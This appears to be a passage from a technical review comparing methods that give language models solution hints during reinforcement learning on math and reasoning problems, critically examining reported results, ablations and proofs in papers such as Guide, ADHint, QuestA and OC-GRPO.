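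HiLL also requires a lot of computation. A problem that the solver fails without hints can require 40 solver responses instead of 8. Each training step took about 3.8 times as long as with GRPO for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, a little longer than with SAGE. As with SAGE, the published comparison fixes the number of steps rather than the amount of computation.

#### Conceptual hints and disguised answers

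Xia and colleagues show the change in style with two pairs of hints. In one problem, a segment of length 1 slides along an axis, and the solver has to find the path of the point where two lines meet. HiLL's 18-word hint suggests writing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. Without the transfer term, the hint is 108 words long, defines the coordinates and specifies which equations to write. The solver succeeded on 13% of attempts with the short hint and 38% with the long one.

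If both hints had been written for the same problem, the short one would have scored higher only if its reliance was at least 0.12 nats per token lower. The penalty can therefore make HiLL favor a more conceptual hint that yields considerably less immediate success.

The other pair is less reassuring. A trapezoid has parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and the problem asks for its shorter diagonal. The hint without the transfer term constructs a triangle and applies the law of cosines. HiLL's shorter hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and adds that the result is "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25:

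$$33^2+14^2-2\times33\times14\times\tfrac57=625.$$

The hint meant to illustrate conceptual guidance comes close to revealing the answer, and the check for leaked answers missed it. A solver could use the hint to guess or confirm 25 without understanding the geometry. In that case, only the few tokens that state the answer might rely heavily on the hint, and dividing by the length of the response would mostly hide that reliance.

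### Hints only after failure

The trainer also has to decide which problems get a hint. Nath and colleagues tested three rules for this in Guide, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the model's average accuracy, in percent, when tested without hints on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 58.1 |
| GRPO without hints | 49.3 | 67.1 |
| Guide, hints only if every plain rollout fails | 51.0 | 70.2 |
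| Guide, hints if fewer than 25% succeed | 50.5 | 69.9 |
| Guide, hints always | 41.0 | 60.0 |

Giving hints on every problem removed most of the benefit of training. The other two rules gave similar results, as one would expect, because they differ only on problems the model solves in exactly one of eight attempts.

Nath and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive guidance, which they say keeps the model from developing robust reasoning. They also offer a theoretical explanation in Lemma 2, which states that selective hints improve hint-free success at least as much as constant hints do. The lemma doesn't follow from the formulas in its proof.

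Let $A_f$ be the average advantage of hinted rollouts when all $k$ plain rollouts fail, and $A_s$ their average advantage when at least one plain rollout succeeds. With $A$ for the advantage term from ordinary training, the proof gives the expected improvements as

$$\Delta_{\text{selective}}=\eta\sum_x\Big[A\,p^2+(1-p)^kA_f\,p\Big],$$

$$\Delta_{\text{always}}=\eta\sum_x\Big[A\,p^2+(1-p)^kA_f\,p+\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)A_s\,p\Big].$$

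Only the last term differs, so subtracting gives

$$\Delta_{\text{selective}}-\Delta_{\text{always}}=-\eta\sum_x\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)A_s\,p.$$

The published proof has $A_f-A_s$ where this expression has $A_s$. Its final step is also wrong. Nath and colleagues argue that $A_f$ is at least as large as $A_s$ and conclude that selective hints do better than constant ones. But that inequality makes their expression zero or negative, which would mean selective hints do no better.

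With the subtraction corrected, selective hints do better than constant hints only if $A_s$ is negative on balance, that is, if hinted rollouts do worse than the pool average. Hinted rollouts usually do better than average. If one of eight plain rollouts succeeds and four of eight hinted ones do, the hinted rollouts have an average advantage of about +0.40. By the formulas, then, constant hints should help more, but in the experiment they lowered the score by 10 points.

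The lemma may also describe a different procedure from the experiment. In the lemma, hinted rollouts are added to plain ones, and the sum covers only problems the model hasn't solved. Nath and colleagues describe the experiment's "always" condition as giving guidance to all rollouts, which would leave the model with no practice without hints. That condition also included problems the model could already solve, where a hint can make every response correct and so remove the training signal.

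Exact reweighting keeps the expected gradient of the hint-free objective the same with any hint, but it can make the gradient estimate noisier. If a hint raises success from 50% to 99%, the variance of the sequence ratio is at least 24, compared with zero without the hint. Guide uses reshaped token ratios instead of the exact ones, so constant hints could also have changed the average direction of the update. The ablation shows that giving hints everywhere can do serious harm, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

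### When hinted and plain rollouts share a group

*ADHint* reports a similar failure in models that reason about images. Each problem gets eight rollouts without a hint and eight that begin with a hint, which is a prefix from a larger model's solution. When GRPO pooled all sixteen to compute advantages, the reward on hinted rollouts rose steadily while the reward on unhinted ones collapsed.

The paper's explanation is that hinted rollouts dominate the update because they succeed more often and the teacher's prefixes are long. Suppose two of the eight plain rollouts and six of the eight hinted ones are correct. The pooled success rate is 0.5, so every correct response has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. The average advantage is +0.5 for the hinted rollouts and −0.5 for the plain ones.

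For tokens that the policy samples itself, an offset like this does no harm on average. But the prefix is fixed across all eight hinted rollouts, so a positive average advantage gives the policy a net push towards writing the teacher's opening. ADHint also masks the prefix in failed rollouts to avoid penalising text that is presumably correct. This raises the average push in this example from 0.5 to 0.75.

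The remedy in *ADHint* rescales the pooled advantages. Let $M$ be the success rate of the whole pool and $m$ the success rate of rollouts of the same kind, plain or hinted. The code multiplies positive advantages by $M/m$ and negative ones by $m/M$. In the example, this gives:

| Rollout | Pooled advantage | Rescaled advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | +1 | +2 |
| Plain, wrong | −1 | −0.5 |
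| Hinted, correct | +1 | +0.67 |
| Hinted, wrong | −1 | −1.5 |

A plain success now counts three times as much as a hinted one. If all the plain rollouts fail, $m$ is zero for them and so are their advantages, as in an ordinary all-fail group. The rescaling only reduces the push toward the teacher's opening from 0.75 to 0.5, so some of this imitation remains.

ADHint limits the remaining imitation of the hint by comparing the entropy of each prefix token's distribution with the average entropy of the model's continuation. A token gets its full gradient if the two entropies match and no gradient if its entropy is less than half or more than twice the average. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing this step lowered average greedy accuracy from 58.6% to 57.0%, a larger drop than removing any other part of the method caused.

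Removing the rescaling lowered the score only to 57.7%, still above the 56.5% that GRPO reached without hints. A model that had lost the ability to work without hints would be unlikely to score that high. The reported score may come from a checkpoint before the collapse. *ADHint* used such checkpoints for baselines that crashed, but doesn't say whether it did so for this ablation.

#### Matching the hint to the problem

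ADHint also sets the length of each prefix according to how often the plain rollouts fail. If the maximum is 20% of the solution, a problem the model solves in two of eight attempts gets roughly the first 15%, with a little random variation. A problem it always solves gets almost no prefix. Replacing this rule with a schedule that shortened every prefix over time lowered greedy accuracy by one point.

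The table gives average accuracy in percent for different maximum lengths, measured without hints on six benchmarks.

| Maximum share of the solution | Greedy decoding | Average of eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| 40% | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| 60% | 56.2 | 57.2 |

With a maximum hint length of 60%, hints gave no benefit over training without them. The best length probably depends on the model and the data, since *ADHint* used 40% for its text-only experiment. In that experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.9% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with ADHint and 50.0% when trained with GRPO. In the image experiments, ADHint used the same number of rollouts per problem as GRPO and took about 28% longer per step, which makes its gains easier to interpret than HiLL's.

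### Shortening the hint during training

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) put the first part of a solution in the prompt and keep it there for the update, but only for problems that the model almost never solves. They start with 26,000 hard problems, add the first half of each solution to the prompt, sample eight responses per problem, and keep the problems that the model gets right at most four times. After a period of training, they shorten the hint to a quarter of the solution and filter the problems again.

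They trained Nemotron-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, for 2,000 steps and tested it on five benchmarks without hints. Its average score rose from 53.1% to 60.3% when the hints gave half the solution throughout training. When they cut the hints to a quarter of the solution after 100 steps, the average reached 63.3%.

Li and colleagues present this as evidence for a curriculum that gradually withdraws help. But the shorter hints were in use for 95% of the run, so the result could mean only that giving a quarter of the solution works better than giving half. A run that gave a quarter from the start would distinguish the two explanations, but they don't report one. The second round of filtering may also have contributed, because it changed which problems the model practised on.

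The result also qualifies Guide's finding about constant hints. Every problem in QuestA's training data came with a hint, yet performance without hints improved by 10 points. So constant hints don't have to damage the hint-free policy when the problems are hard enough and the hints still leave the model some of the reasoning to do. The model also improved on its training problems when Li and colleagues removed the hints. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the number of problems it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 11 to 5.

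A hint containing a quarter of the solution was too much in the early POPE experiments but worked here. Differences in the model, the solutions or the filtering could explain this.

#### The last stage, without a hint

Li and colleagues added a final stage without hints after the quarter-length stage and found no significant improvement. Such a stage would seem natural if hints are meant to prepare the model to solve problems without them.

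Their theory would suggest otherwise. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing the hint by itself and the same chance of finishing the solution once it has the hint. It needs about a million attempts to solve the problem without the hint, but about a thousand with it. After it has learned to finish from the hint, it also needs only about a thousand attempts without the hint. Li and colleagues use this idea to show that, in a tabular setting, there is a training algorithm that can reach at least 99% hint-free success with roughly the square root of the original number of samples.

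A tabular policy can only get better at solving a problem without its hint by practicing it without the hint. A language model may have transferred enough from the hinted stages that little remained to learn. Or the problems it still couldn't solve may have gone back to producing groups in which every attempt failed once the hints were gone. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations, but the success rate on each training problem at the start of the last stage would.

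Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also anneals its hints during training. KnowRL instead searches for the least guidance sufficient for each problem, as do SAGE and OC-GRPO. However, even a short hint can provide most of the solution, as the trapezoid example shows. Checking the largest token-level reliance in each correct response, as well as the average, would help catch such hints with little extra computation, because the code already computes every token's probability with and without the hint.

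## Comparisons of the two choices

Most papers on hinted training compare their method with GRPO without hints. This comparison can show whether hints help, but not whether the update should keep them. Agrawal and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, training OC-GRPO, which removes the hint and reweights, alongside three methods that keep it. OC-GRPO had the highest average accuracy on new problems at all three model sizes. But on the hard training problems, one of the methods that keep the hint solved more in a single attempt, even without hints.

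### The OC-GRPO experiment

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 595 MATH problems it had failed in all 64 attempts, and used the same rule to choose separate sets for the 3B and 1.5B Qwen2.5 models. They trained LoRA adapters with identical optimiser settings for four passes through the data. They report the final checkpoint rather than the best one, which removes one source of inflated scores.

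The test problems came from AIME exams from 1983 to 2026, from Gaokao2023, which draws on China's college entrance examination, and from the olympiad-level OmniMath. The models wrote 16 responses to each problem, without hints.

Agrawal and colleagues wrote their own implementations of the three competing methods, POPE, PrefixRL and BREAD. BREAD, a 2025 method described by Wang and colleagues, uses binary search to find a hint length at which some rollouts are correct and others are wrong. For example, if every rollout is correct when the hint is half of the solution, the search moves to a quarter, and if every rollout then fails, it moves to three eighths. All three methods keep the hint in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance ratio.

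Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Method | 7B | 3B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.8 / 49.0 | 22.0 / 45.9 | 17.2 / 37.7 |
| GRPO without hints | 27.8 / 49.6 | 23.5 / 46.0 | 17.6 / 39.0 |
| PrefixRL | 28.4 / 50.3 | 23.4 / 46.1 | 16.4 / 38.7 |
| BREAD | 29.5 / 50.7 | 22.7 / 45.3 | 17.5 / 39.2 |
| POPE | 30.3 / 51.4 | 24.0 / 44.6 | 17.9 / 39.6 |
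| OC-GRPO-Adaptive | 30.8 / 51.0 | 24.4 / 45.6 | 18.9 / 40.8 |
| OC-GRPO-Fixed | 31.7 / 51.4 | 25.2 / 45.8 | 19.4 / 38.5 |

At pass@1, OC-GRPO-Fixed beats GRPO by 3.9 points at 7B, 1.7 at 3B and 1.8 at 1.5B. It beats POPE by 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5 points at the same sizes. At pass@16, it ties with POPE at 7B and falls slightly below GRPO at 3B and 1.5B. So OC-GRPO-Fixed seems mostly to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within 16 attempts.

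Agrawal and colleagues conclude that methods which keep the hint do worse than GRPO in small models, and that transfer from hinted to hint-free problems therefore depends on model capacity. Their results only partly support this. PrefixRL and BREAD score below GRPO at both 3B and 1.5B, but two of those four drops are just 0.1 points, and every score at these sizes comes from a single seed. POPE beats GRPO at every size, though its gain shrinks from 2.5 points at 7B to 0.5 and 0.3 at the smaller sizes. That fits the capacity explanation, but OC-GRPO-Fixed's gain also falls by more than half.

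Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend for BREAD. BREAD matched GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B but beat it by 1.4 points on the 3B model. They used the base models and different training problems, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the effect of model size is not yet clear.

### How much depends on Gaokao2023

Agrawal and colleagues ran three seeds at 7B. The scores below are pass@1 in percent, with the standard deviation over seeds.

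| Method | AIME | Gaokao2023 | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 17.5 ± 0.6 | 44.0 ± 3.2 | 22.0 ± 0.8 |
| PrefixRL | 18.6 ± 0.7 | 43.9 ± 1.8 | 22.6 ± 0.8 |
| BREAD | 19.3 ± 0.3 | 46.0 ± 1.2 | 23.3 ± 0.0 |
| POPE | 18.7 ± 0.2 | 48.9 ± 2.1 | 23.2 ± 0.8 |
| OC-GRPO-Adaptive | 18.0 ± 0.5 | 50.5 ± 0.1 | 23.9 ± 0.3 |
| OC-GRPO-Fixed | 19.1 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 2.3 | 24.3 ± 0.7 |

OC-GRPO-Fixed's advantage over plain GRPO looks reliable, since it is more than three standard errors on each benchmark. Its advantage over POPE is less certain. Nearly two thirds of that advantage comes from Gaokao2023, where the difference is 2.7 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. The difference in the overall average is 1.6 to 2.2 standard errors, depending on how correlated a seed's scores are across the three benchmarks. With only three seeds per method, this is suggestive but not conclusive.

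Without Gaokao2023, the methods' scores are much closer. The average of AIME and OmniMath is 21.7% for OC-GRPO-Fixed, 21.3% for BREAD, about 21% for POPE and OC-GRPO-Adaptive, and 19.8% for GRPO. BREAD and OC-GRPO-Adaptive are a natural pair for comparing the two updates because both choose hints during training, and BREAD is slightly ahead on this average. OC-GRPO-Adaptive's higher overall average is due entirely to Gaokao2023.

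Scores on Gaokao2023 also vary for reasons unrelated to training. The untrained 7B model has a pass@1 of 44.2% in the main results and 42.0% in an appendix, although its pass@16 is 64.7% in both. Agrawal and colleagues don't explain this 2.2-point difference, which is almost as large as the gap between OC-GRPO-Fixed and POPE.

Gaokao2023 accounts for about two thirds of OC-GRPO-Fixed's lead over POPE at 3B, where the gap on that benchmark is 2.3 points, and almost nine tenths at 1.5B, where the gap is 3.9 points. If scores vary across seeds as much at these sizes as at 7B, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so either gap could be due to chance. However, OC-GRPO-Fixed beats POPE on Gaokao2023 at all three sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

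### Training problems without the hint

The ranking changes on the hard problems that the models trained on. Each cell again gives pass@1, then pass@16, in percent.

| Method | 7B | 3B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.7 / 4.7 | 0.3 / 5.0 | 1.2 / 7.3 |
| GRPO without hints | 1.0 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 6.2 | 1.8 / 7.4 |
| PrefixRL | 4.0 / 11.8 | 4.5 / 11.6 | 2.0 / 11.3 |
| BREAD | 5.7 / 13.8 | 4.7 / 13.3 | 2.4 / 11.8 |
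| POPE | 6.8 / 13.2 | 6.1 / 14.3 | 2.9 / 10.9 |
| OC-GRPO-Adaptive | 2.5 / 10.0 | 1.7 / 6.1 | 0.5 / 8.4 |
| OC-GRPO-Fixed | 6.2 / 14.8 | 1.3 / 9.4 | 2.5 / 10.4 |

Agrawal and colleagues don't state whether these tests included hints, but the tests almost certainly did not. The untrained 7B model solved only 4.7% of the problems in 16 attempts, and it would have solved far more with prefixes chosen to produce at least one success in eight.

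POPE has the highest pass@1 at every size. At 7B, its lead over OC-GRPO-Fixed is smaller than the variation between seeds, and OC-GRPO-Fixed leads at pass@16. The two are also close at 1.5B. They differ widely only at 3B, where POPE reaches 6.1% and OC-GRPO-Fixed barely improves on GRPO. The 3B result comes from one seed, but PrefixRL and BREAD also easily beat OC-GRPO-Fixed at that size.

These scores estimate $J$, the hint-free objective that OC-GRPO's correction targets, so if the correction works as intended, its benefit should appear here first. However, methods that optimise a different objective often improve $J$ more. A likely reason is that the exact reweighted gradient, unlike the hint-present one, shrinks as the hint-free success rate falls, and that rate is close to zero on these problems.

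POPE raised pass@1 on the training problems, tested without hints, by 6.1 points at 7B, 5.8 at 3B and 1.7 at 1.5B. What the models learned with hints therefore transferred to the bare problems about as well at 3B as at 7B, even though POPE's benefit on new problems had mostly disappeared at 3B. Some of the improvement presumably came from the bare problems in POPE's training data.

Memorisation may be one reason the results differ between old and new problems. Each hinted problem comes with the same prefix in all four passes, so a model updated with the hint kept in could learn that particular solution without learning a method that works on other problems. Memorisation can't fully explain the results, because POPE also beat GRPO on new problems at all three sizes.

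OC-GRPO's gains on new problems may have little to do with learning to solve hard ones. For example, OC-GRPO-Adaptive's pass@1 on the hard training problems fell from 1.2% to 0.5% at 1.5B, yet its average on new problems rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Similarly, plain GRPO at 3B raised the Gaokao2023 score from 38.2% to 41.6% while solving only 1% of its training problems.

Reinforcement learning can raise average accuracy by making existing abilities more reliable. Nath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes without hints. At every size, most of the progress came from problems that the model could already solve within 16 attempts before training.

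OC-GRPO might encourage this kind of improvement because it gives failures larger weights. If failed responses often share a fault, such as an unfinished solution or a missing final answer, making them less likely could help on any benchmark. Counting the responses with no extractable answer before and after training would help check this. Testing the model on new problems that it had also failed 64 times would help show whether it had memorised the training problems or improved on hard problems more generally. Agrawal and colleagues report neither check.

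### Differences besides the context

Comparing POPE with OC-GRPO-Fixed nearly isolates the effect of the update, because both started from the same model, used the same optimiser and trained on each problem with and without a hint. But the methods differ in clipping as well as context. With one update per batch, POPE's ratios are always 1, so its clip has no effect, while OC-GRPO's clip can remove gradients from the first step. OC-GRPO's better results on new problems could therefore come from the weights, the clip or both.

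The instructions may have put POPE at a disadvantage. For partial solutions, Agrawal and colleagues tell the model, "Do not repeat, copy, or paraphrase the reference text." In POPE's experiments, a similar instruction weakened transfer to problems without hints. If the re-implementation used the shared prompt, as the description of a common training set implies, it discouraged the repetition of the hint that POPE relies on. However, the instruction tested in POPE told the model to begin at the next new step, whereas Agrawal and colleagues ask for an independent solution, which might bring the response closer to one written without a hint.

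PrefixRL differed more from its original version, which takes prefixes from correct responses that the model wrote itself. The shared dataset uses MATH's reference solutions instead. Training also lasted only about 150 updates, whereas in the original experiments with very long prefixes, hint-free accuracy had measurably improved only after 800 steps.

The amount of training probably also differed between methods. According to an appendix, the adaptive methods trained on the original problems without the hinted copies, which would give BREAD and OC-GRPO-Adaptive about 75 updates each. According to a footnote, however, every baseline's training set included the copies. Plain GRPO presumably trained without them too, since adding them would make it identical to the re-implemented POPE. Some of OC-GRPO-Fixed's advantage over these three methods could therefore come from making twice as many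 updates.

All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and predate the long-reasoning models on which POPE based its account of transfer. According to that account, models that backtrack less should benefit less from keeping the hint during the update, so this experiment may understate how well that choice works on newer reasoning models. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ for larger models and for tasks other than mathematics.

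### OC-GRPO with other hints

Agrawal and colleagues also replaced the solution prefixes with written hints at five levels. The first level uses only a failed attempt, and the second compares that attempt with the reference solution. The third gives a strategy, the fourth adds key intermediate calculations, and the fifth paraphrases the whole solution.

The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over three seeds. The last two columns are averages of the published scores on five benchmarks: the three from the main experiment, plus OlympiadBench and Minerva.

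| Training | Hard training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 26.6 | 48.1 |
| GRPO without hints | 0.7 | 28.3 | 48.8 |
| OC-GRPO, fixed hints | 2.7 | 28.0 | 49.2 |
| OC-GRPO, adaptive hints | 1.4 | 29.7 | 49.7 |
| OC-GRPO, self-correction | 0.7 | 28.6 | 49.4 |
| OC-GRPO, adaptive hints from a frontier model | 0.8 | 29.3 | 49.6 |

In OC-GRPO, fixed hints gave the best pass@1 on the training problems but the lowest on new problems among the trained models. All four OC-GRPO variants remove the hint for the update and reweight, so this pattern can arise even when the variants don't differ in whether they keep the hint. This weakens the argument that keeping the hint caused the similar pattern in POPE. The fixed-hint results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points on Gaokao2023, so their low average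 may reflect one bad seed.

Written hints did not improve on solution prefixes. On the three benchmarks from the main experiment, fixed written hints averaged 28.4% and fixed prefixes 31.7%, even though the written-hint runs used the best checkpoint on a validation set and the prefix runs used the last one. Adaptive written hints averaged 30.3%, close to the 30.8% for adaptive prefixes. None of these runs kept the hint when the policy was updated, so we can't tell from them whether the better choice of update depends on the kind of hint.

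### Guide's results against GRPO

Nath and colleagues tested Guide, the other reweighted method, on larger models. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with responses of up to about 4,000 tokens, then extended the context to 8,000 tokens for a 7B and a 32B model. The macro-average weights the seven benchmarks equally, and the micro-average weights all problems equally. All scores are percentages.

| Model and context | Method | Macro pass@1 | Macro pass@16 | Micro pass@1 |
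|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4K | GRPO | 49.3 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| 7B, 4K | Guide | 51.0 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| 7B, 8K | GRPO | 49.3 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| 7B, 8K | Guide | 49.6 | 72.2 | 71.2 |
| 32B, 8K | GRPO | 52.9 | 71.8 | 74.5 |
| 32B, 8K | Guide | 56.3 | 74.1 | 76.4 |

Guide beats GRPO in every row and, unlike OC-GRPO-Fixed, also clearly raises pass@16. But the macro-average depends heavily on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. At 32B, Guide scored 32.7% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 20.0%, a gap that accounts for more than half of Guide's 3.4-point lead. At 7B with the longer context, Guide scored 16.7% and GRPO 26.7%, which almost cancelled Guide's gains on the other benchmarks. Guide's micro-average lead is steadier, at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9 points.

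The published confidence intervals are weak evidence of how much results vary between training runs. Several of GRPO's scores have an interval of exactly zero over five runs with greedy decoding. Five separately trained models would be very unlikely to get identical scores, so the intervals most likely come from repeated tests of one trained model.

These experiments don show whether it is better to keep or remove the hint during the update, because the GRPO baseline had no hints. Guide differs from that baseline in collecting hinted rollouts, in how it updates on them, and in the extra computation it uses for them. A method that kept the same GPT-4o hints during the update might have done better or worse. The hinted successes probably helped, since dropping uninformative groups doesn't explain the gain. A version of GRPO that discarded groups with all right or all wrong answers reached only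 47.9% in the 4K setting.

Scores from different papers don't show which choice is better. Scaf-GRPO, which keeps the hint, reached 50.9% over seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Guide, which removes it, reached 51.0%. But Scaf-GRPO gained 5.7 points over its paper's GRPO baseline, while Guide gained 1.7 over its own. The baselines differ by about 4 points, so differences in training and testing could easily outweigh the effect of keeping or removing the hint.

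### Tests that change only the update's context

A clean test would use the same hinted rollouts for two updates and vary only whether the trained policy's probabilities are computed with the hint in context. The closest published example is the SAGE ablation by Liao and colleagues, in which computing the log-probability without the hint lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 56.5%. This 2.7-point drop was three times as large as the drop from restricting SAGE to a single hint level.

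This result supports keeping the hint over removing it without a correction, at least for one model and one set of problems. Liao and colleagues mention no importance weight in the version without the hint, so the ablation doesn't appear to test the update used by Guide and OC-GRPO. The two versions also have different weights after the first update, so they sample different responses from then on. Their hints diverge too, because SAGE has the model write its own.

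A search of the POPE and PrefixRL papers, and of work published since July 2026, found no comparison of the update that keeps the hint with the reweighted update on the same rollouts. POPE's ablation of its instructions changes the responses, and Xia and colleagues vary the hints but not the update.

Researchers could run the missing test of the two choices without a full training run. They could save a batch of hinted rollouts from one checkpoint, compute one update with the hint kept and one with it removed, both from the same weights, and measure how each changes the success rate without hints. On problems the model almost never solves, a single small step might change accuracy too little to detect, so they could instead measure how much each update raises the log-probability of correct responses that the model had written without hints. They could repeat this at several points in training.

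Papers on more recent methods add arguments and useful controls but don't directly compare the two choices. *Beacon* removes the hint for the update and reweights, and reports the highest average among the open-source models it evaluates on 13 visual reasoning benchmarks. That result reflects the whole method, including supervised training on trajectories from a stronger model and a reward that discourages unnecessary tool use, so it can't show the effect of the update alone.

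*SPROUT* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, gives a reason to avoid removing hints. An agent that receives a hint often recites it or uses it to justify later actions, and once the training code deletes the hint, those turns remain "without a visible cause". SPROUT instead writes the guidance as a turn in the agent's own voice, with brief reasoning and real tool calls, and trains on that turn with the others. The later turns then have the same context in sampling and training. A mismatch remains only in the guidance turn, because the code still removes the review context used to write it. The paper supports this format over hints by argument and doesn't report a measured comparison of the two.

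*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) raises doubt about whether hints help. Its hint states how to set up the problem, and the chance of including it falls steadily to zero over about 60 training steps. The share of setup claims that the model stated rose from 55% to 92% while the hint was available, so the model did use it. Hinted rollouts also succeeded more often early in training. But on matched data the final model scored only 0.09 points higher than its control, with an interval from −1.38 to +1.75.

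The same experiment replaced the hint with an equally long checklist that had no useful content. The real hint did better than the checklist on only one benchmark, PhysUniBench-OE, by 3.9 points. Neither Guide nor OC-GRPO reports such a control, so some of their gains over plain GRPO could come from changing the prompt rather than the information in the hint.
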